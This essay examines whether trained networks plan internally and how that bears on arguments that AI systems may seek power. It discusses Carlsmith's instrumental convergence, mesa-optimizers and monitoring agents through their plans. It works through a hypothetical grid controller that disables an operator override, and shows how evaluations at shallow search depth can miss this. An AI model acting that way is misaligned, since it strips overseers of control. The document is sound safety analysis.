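Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, used fairly easy competition mathematics to measure how hard a problem a model can solve when it has to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the problems that take a strong high-school competitor about 3.5 minutes, and this time horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. If the trend continued, the best models would reach about nine minutes by the end of 2026. Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

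A network can do many calculations in parallel, so a problem that takes a person several minutes may not require a long sequence of steps from it. Questions that chain facts together control the number of steps better. For example, to answer "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?", the model has to find the age before it can look up the element. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested such questions with and without *filler*, a string of numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question.

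| Model | Two facts, no filler | Two facts, filler | Three facts, no filler | Three facts, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% with two facts and 3.9% with three. Every model scored at or near chance with four. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning completely and counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high, because the service that ran the model may not always have returned its reasoning.

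Filler tokens help, even though they contain no information about the problem, because they let the model do more computation in parallel. They do not lengthen the longest chain of sequential steps. In a transformer, information from one token can reach a later token only at a higher layer, so a 40-layer model still has at most 40 layers in sequence. Written reasoning and the Sokoban agents' thinking steps do not have this limit.

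Chained facts are difficult partly because the model has to recall them. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every question with two or three links and more than 75% of those with four. Performance also depends on how the model learned the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts could not combine two of them without written reasoning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

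Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the need for recall by using a path-finding task. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point, and the prompt lists all their links in shuffled order. Given the end of one path, the model has to name the first point after the centre on that path. Nothing near the centre shows which path is right, so the model has to trace the whole path.

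Xu and colleagues found that a small transformer could learn to find paths of up to three steps without writing out the steps. GPT-4o and the largest Qwen model they tested reached five steps after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, reached seven with only a few examples in its prompt. The threshold for success was low, since a model only had to do detectably better than chance. When models were allowed to write out their steps, they learned to solve 20-step paths after just 20 training updates.

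The task is narrower than planning in a game. Each point on a path has only one point before it, so a model that works backward from the end never has to choose. The task measures how long a chain the model can follow in one pass, but gives little evidence of how well it can compare plans.

Xu and colleagues found that adding layers to the small transformer did not raise the limit. They also found that large models trained on five-step paths could solve some eight-step ones, while models trained only on six-step paths learned nothing. The models could therefore carry out a longer computation than they could learn from right and wrong answers alone, so the number of layers does not explain the limit.

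Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, had already shown that whether a transformer learns to search depends heavily on its training examples. They trained small transformers to find the next step toward a goal in a graph. In randomly generated graphs, most goals were only a step or two away, and models trained on them did badly on longer routes. When they balanced short and long routes and removed shortcuts that let a model answer without searching, a six-layer model learned to search almost perfectly.

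Tracing which information moved between tokens showed that the model searches from every point at once. For each point, the model stores a set of points that can be reached from it, and each layer merges overlapping sets. If point 1 can reach 3 and point 3 can reach 5, the next layer records that 1 can reach 5. The distance covered can double each time, so three rounds of merging can extend a one-step link to eight steps. Garfinkel's argument that eight layers are too few for planning assumes that each step of look-ahead needs its own step of computation, but this method can cover several steps of look-ahead in one layer. However, the prompt here lists every link, while a chess network would first have to work out which positions follow from which.

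Training becomes much less reliable as the graphs grow, and larger models did not solve the problem. Models needed fewer layers when they wrote out the search, but Saparov and colleagues' small models still struggled with larger graphs. Xu and colleagues had more success with written steps, probably because they fine-tuned large pretrained models on a simpler task.

For a game-playing network, this makes the mixture of training positions important. Every game that ends in checkmate contains positions one, two and three moves before the end, so self-play supplies both short and long problems. A network could learn to look one move ahead near the end of the game and then extend the same computation to earlier positions. Cruz found that Leela seems to use one mechanism at several distances into the future, as one would expect if it had learned this way, but nobody has traced that mechanism through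 training.

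## What kind of planning the power-seeking argument needs

Leela's network can look ahead without a search program, and KataGo can search millions of positions and still lose to a weak opponent. How much this matters for arguments about power-seeking depends on the role planning plays in them.

### From planning to power

Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that controls an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, A and B, but its objective is faulty, so in certain storms it sends electricity only to town A. This may do great harm, but it is not power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to calculate better ways of supplying town A, or resisted when people tried to take back control of the grid.

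Carlsmith's *instrumental convergence* hypothesis is that a capable, strategically aware system that plans in pursuit of a faulty objective will by default seek power in some circumstances. The reasoning assumes that in some situation the system plans toward the faulty objective, that gaining or keeping power in that situation would serve the objective, and that the model the system plans with is good enough to reveal this.

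The second premise often holds, because power helps with most objectives. But the usefulness of power is not enough to make an agent seek it. *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk* uses a distinction from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow to separate the claim that power is useful for many goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it. The latter claim needs an account of how an agent chooses what to do, and planning provides one.

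Suppose, with invented numbers for the grid example, that a storm lasts eight hours and the objective counts the hours town A has full power. If the system leaves the override in place, the operators use it after two hours and the score is 2. If the system first disables the override, the score is 8. A system that predicts both outcomes and chooses the action with the higher score will disable the override, even if nobody rewarded it for doing so.

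In a later essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith warns that having some incentive to seek power is not enough. The best power-seeking option has to beat the best alternative overall. Carlsmith does not write this as a formula or assume that an agent calculates expected values exactly, but a simple version would be

$$pA + (1-p)F - I > S,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $A$ the value of succeeding, $F$ the value of failing, $I$ the system's aversion to what it would have to do along the way, and $S$ the value of carrying on normally. Suppose the attempt to disable the override works half the time and otherwise leads to an immediate shutdown, for a score of 0. The attempt is then worth 4, which still beats 2. With a chance of success below 25%, it would not be worth making. An aversion to disobeying the operators worth 3 points would also prevent it.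 Planning lets the system make this comparison, but the result depends on its motives and options.

### Search, look-ahead or neither

An explicit search could select disabling the override by listing actions, simulating each and comparing the scores. A network could make the same choice in one forward pass if a representation of the operators stepping in after two hours made disabling the override more probable. None of the three premises depends on where the prediction takes place. In the exchange with Garfinkel, Carlsmith said that planning in the loose sense is enough, because simulations let an agent notice incentives to seek power and respond to them.

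Carlsmith also thought a system could seek power even if its earlier planning had not lastingly improved it. For example, developers might train several planners that do not seek power, then train one that runs more sophisticated simulations and finds, on some inputs, that power would help. He accepted, though, that planning which improves a system's policy without new data adds a danger of its own, because the resulting behaviour is harder to anticipate.

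Carlsmith sets a stricter standard in the later essay. The system must be able to search over plans and choose among them by some criteria, and the search must include a plan for seeking power. A network that develops only the line its habits suggest might never consider such a plan. The plan also has to drive the behaviour, which Leela's winning lines fail to do in the forgotten puzzles. Finally, the system has to keep to the plan, which Ruoss and colleagues' chess program failed to do when it switched between different checkmates.

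A system may fail to consider a plan because its values rule the plan out or because it overlooks the plan. Most employees never think about embezzling from their company, and would reject the idea if they did. A sociopath who would feel no guilt about robbing an elderly neighbour might never have thought of it. Carlsmith finds it more worrying to rely on the second kind of omission, because safety then depends on a capable system continuing to make mistakes by its own standards. If a raw policy misses a useful way to gain power only because its look-ahead is short, adding search could lead the system to find it.

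Some power-seeking may need no planning at all. Carlsmith allowed that training could produce fixed habits that favour power, comparing them to the rigid routines of the *Sphex* wasp. A possible example comes from an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The agents earned no reward for touching these objects, but Carlsmith notes that both teams learned strategies that depended on controlling them. Hiders locked away ramps they had no use for, which kept the seekers from climbing them. How much planning this involved is unclear, and the reward for staying hidden could have reinforced the habit of locking ramps without any planning.

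Carlsmith's report also sketches a version of the argument that does not mention planning. If a system reliably brings about some kind of outcome across many complex circumstances, and we expect that ability to carry over to a new circumstance where power would help, we should expect the system to seek power there. This version depends almost entirely on the ability carrying over. A habit of locking ramps gives us no reason to expect an agent to disable an override it has never encountered, whereas a planner needs only to predict what disabling it would do. Carlsmith therefore considers the argument strongest when it assumes something like planning.

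Training against visible power-seeking should weaken habits that favour it, and might also teach a planner to avoid plans that involve it. Carlsmith takes the second possibility seriously but suspects it is hard to achieve. The planner would have to keep using an accurate model of the world while consistently rejecting power-seeking, even when that model predicts it would be useful.

### Turning up the search

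Carlsmith agreed with Garfinkel that a system is more worrying if extra search makes it stronger without retraining. He connected this to Eliezer Yudkowsky's concern about an "intelligence dial" that someone could turn up by letting a program's loops run longer.

Tests at one search depth may not reveal how a controller behaves at another. Suppose that disabling the override takes four steps, each with a small penalty, and that the fifth step brings a reward that outweighs them. A three-step search reaches only the penalties, so the controller leaves the override alone unless its value estimates already reflect the later reward. Developers who tested it at that depth would see it behave well, but at a depth of six it would disable the override.

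How much a longer search helps depends on the rest of the system. Longer searches kept improving MuZero in Go but soon stopped helping it in Atari games, and they did not make KataGo safe from attack. Developers can test a system with the longest search they intend to allow, but this does not help if someone else later raises the limit.

Removing the search still leaves ways to adjust how much computation goes into a decision. The DRC improves slightly with a few thinking steps, and a reasoning model can write for longer. Anyone with a way of evaluating outcomes and a model of the environment can also add a search to a raw policy. For Leela, even a very short search recovers many of the forgotten puzzles.

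Carlsmith gives the related example of a company that uses several AI systems to set its strategy. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system plans even though none of its parts needs to be a planner. It is therefore risky to call a policy network safe because it does not search, unless one also knows what other people will connect it to.

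### Direct and amortized optimization

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that search and trained policies differ in how far they can depart from past behaviour. A *direct optimizer* computes the best response to a situation when it arises. An *amortized optimizer* learns from examples of good responses and then produces one without solving the problem again. If $R(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$, the direct optimizer chooses

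$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a R(s,a).$$

The amortized optimizer instead uses a function $f_\phi$ whose parameters come from training on a dataset $D$ of situations and good actions:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a^*)\sim D}\big[L(a^*, f_\phi(s))\big],$$

where $L$ measures the error. AlphaZero's search is mostly direct and its network is amortized.

With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer would find the best action available, however strange, while an amortized one would find the best possible summary of its examples. Millidge argued that if those examples contain almost nothing dangerous, more computation should make an amortized system safer, since it would copy them more exactly. The main risk would be that it generalizes badly to unfamiliar situations. Millidge also expected amortized systems to show fewer sudden jumps in ability, because they need a great deal of data to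 improve, whereas a chess search needs only the rules and enough time.

Leela's forgotten puzzles are consistent with this, since the search finds sacrifices that the raw policy does not choose. But in practice, direct optimizers depend on amortized parts, which is why KataGo's search inherited its network's blind spot. A search that relies on a learned evaluation cannot depart from its training as freely as one that examines every line to the end.

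In replies to Millidge, one critic objected that researchers can describe any behaviour as modelling a distribution, so the description does not make a system harmless. Asking for safe data may just move the problem, since someone would still have to know which behaviour is safe. Another critic doubted that scaling laws, which predict how performance on familiar kinds of data improves with size, could predict behaviour on unfamiliar data. Nobody can list all the ways new situations might differ from old ones.

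A further objection is that a reinforcement learning agent collects its own training examples. With enough exploration, it will come across the actions that a direct optimizer would have found, and if they earn reward, it will learn to repeat them. Developers would then have to remove the dangerous actions from the data, which might be as hard as removing them from a search. The objection is especially strong for AlphaZero, because its training examples are search results. If the search discovers an unexpected trick, the policy learns it in the next round of training. Staying close to the training data is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the process that produced the data was safe.

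Millidge's argument also assumes that an amortized system contains no direct optimizer. Millidge acknowledged that training might create one inside the network, but thought a fixed number of layers made a powerful one unlikely. A critic replied that nobody knows enough about feedforward networks to be confident of this.

### Whether training favours inner search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the main case for expecting it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A system can therefore produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does no searching itself, because a person searched for a suitable design. A *mesa-optimizer* is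 an optimizer produced by training, and the objective it uses in its search, its *mesa-objective*, may differ from the training objective.

In one of their examples, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red and earns a reward for reaching doors. It would get the same training score whether it learned to look for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that looks for red things would competently go to the wrong place. This is how a trained planner could acquire the faulty objective that Carlsmith's argument assumes.

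To explain why training might produce a search, they measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so ten bits pick one option out of 1,024. Suppose that training supplies $P$ bits in total and that the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search that supplies $x$ bits whenever the system runs, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then receives

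$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x.$$

The next table is an invented example with $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = 10x^2$.

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation with no inner search | Best value of $x$ | Bits per situation with the best inner search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 100.25 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

In what Hubinger and colleagues call a toy model, an inner search is hardly worth building when there are ten kinds of situation, but with a thousand the best strategy is to devote everything to it, because the search can adapt to each situation as it arises. The model assumes that nothing learned in one kind of situation helps in another, which fits board games poorly. Chess positions have much in common, so the relevant number of kinds, $N$, is far smaller than the number of positions.

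They also argue that if training is biased toward simple solutions, it might produce a general method for solving mazes even when the agent only ever sees one maze. A method for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn through a long one.

The forum post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* replies that this is the kind of simplicity human programmers value. The shortest program for sorting a list probably shuffles it at random until it is in order, which is hopelessly slow. A neural network is trained under fixed limits on computation and memory, and the post gives the example of 50 sequential steps, 100 million operations per step and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Training favors whatever gives the best approximate answers within those limits. Every poor candidate that an inner search examines uses computation that could have gone to better rules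 of thumb.

The two positions overlap. Hubinger and colleagues also expect limits on running time to favour heuristics prepared during training, and they expect memory between steps to favour inner search. The post makes an exception for agents in randomized mazes, where few shortcuts exist. On either view, we would therefore expect more search in a recurrent Sokoban agent than in a feedforward chess network, and the circuit studies found roughly this. The DRC develops rival routes and chooses between them, while the evidence that Leela compares lines is weak.

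Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "search" means. The post counts a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) uses the term for a general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan. Such a method might repeatedly break the problem into subproblems, as people do, and rarely evaluate a complete solution. *Searching for Search* concludes that researchers do not really know what "search" covers, or which kinds to expect inside a network.

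Chess allows a partial test. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that a standard agent with no built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. Ruoss and colleagues' network and Leela's both play well with little or no search, and nobody has found anything like a full tree search inside either. The prediction therefore looks too strong, although "something like" leaves room for dispute. Both networks also learned from the results of searches, which may have made it easier to play well without searching.

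*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* tentatively suggests that AlphaZero's policy network probably does not search. But because the network learned to imitate search results, it might go wrong in unfamiliar situations much as a searching system would.

The step from planning to power-seeking holds even if training rarely favours inner search, because it only requires that a system's predictions affect its choices, not that the system evaluate many candidates. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives. Developers can also build planning in deliberately. Carlsmith puts more weight on this than on planning that emerges by accident, because so many valuable tasks seem to call for planning. But Carlsmith adds that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for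 a task.

### Reading the plan before the agent acts

Explicit search may be riskier in some respects, but it also leaves a record of what the agent is considering. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* measured how useful such a record is. It tested four Sokoban agents: MuZero and Thinker, which plan with a learned model; the DRC; and IMPALA, a model-free agent that shows no sign of planning.

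The researchers ran each trained agent for 50,000 steps and used the data to train a separate network to predict the agent's next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. One version of the predictor received only the current board and action. A second version also received information from inside the agent: the line that MuZero's search had visited most, all the lines that Thinker had imagined, the DRC's memory at every tick, or the last convolutional layer of IMPALA.

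With the full data, access to the plan raised accuracy for MuZero from 40% to 87%. Thinker showed a similar gain, although it learned to plan by itself. The gains for the DRC and IMPALA were only moderate. Since IMPALA improved too, the DRC's gain may come from a more convenient description of the board rather than from its plan.

The researchers also used the predictor to forecast whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five moves. The DRC's and IMPALA's internal activity did not help with this at all, probably because the blue square had no effect on reward, so training did little to make the agents represent it. MuZero and Thinker, by contrast, had world models that the researchers had trained to predict the whole board, including the blue square. Someone monitoring an agent may care about side effects that its reward ignores.

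Agents without explicit plans can still be predictable. When the researchers ran the DRC and IMPALA for five steps in an accurate learned model of Sokoban, the predictions were better than those from MuZero's and Thinker's plans. But this advantage depends on the model's accuracy. When they made the model worse by shrinking it, randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions, or showing the agent's position inaccurately, predictions of actions generally suffered less if they used explicit plans. A plan made with a poor model can still show what the agent intends to do, while an agent run inside that model may encounter strange boards and behave in ways it never would in the real game.

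The comparison also favours explicit plans in one respect, because the predictor had to learn from raw activity what the DRC's memory meant. Researchers have decoded the DRC's plans with probes, so a hidden plan can become quite readable once they know where in the network to look, but finding it took several detailed studies of one small network. MuZero's planned moves are available by design, although the agent searches again after each move and may abandon them.

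The study covers only one game, and a five-step plan in Sokoban is easy to check. A person could not read the thousands of lines of play in a large search, and a language model's written plan may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* points out that even very simple programs can behave unpredictably, so a search whose code is easy to understand may still be less predictable than a tangled collection of heuristics. A readable plan for the next few moves helps with this problem only if it includes the surprising behavior.

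### Planning on a board and planning in the world

AlphaZero plans more thoroughly than any of the networks without search, but it poses no risk of the kind Carlsmith describes. Its actions are moves, its model predicts positions, and its objective is to win the game. Even if its programmers let it search a billion times longer, every node in the tree would still be a position on the board. More search time might sometimes improve its choice of move, but it has no way to represent the computers that would provide that time.

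Within the game, AlphaZero does something much like seeking power. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, and a chess program that wins a queen or restricts the opponent's pieces gains options that help it to win. A stronger search makes it better at this. The behaviour is confined to the game because AlphaZero's model and objective cover only the game.

To be strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense, a system would need to choose its actions using a model that is about as accurate as a human's on questions such as what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. A language model may have much of the necessary knowledge from its training text while planning only a few steps ahead in a forward pass. Its knowledge is closer to that of the systems in the argument than AlphaZero's is, even though AlphaZero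 has better search. A system warrants closer attention if it has a broad model of the world and also compares long courses of action, whether in its activations, in written reasoning or with an external program.

In the later essay, Carlsmith also requires that a system care about consequences in the world over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might recognise that more computers would help but have no time to acquire them. An agent asked to help a company grow over five years would have time, and Carlsmith expects that people will want AI systems to do this kind of work.
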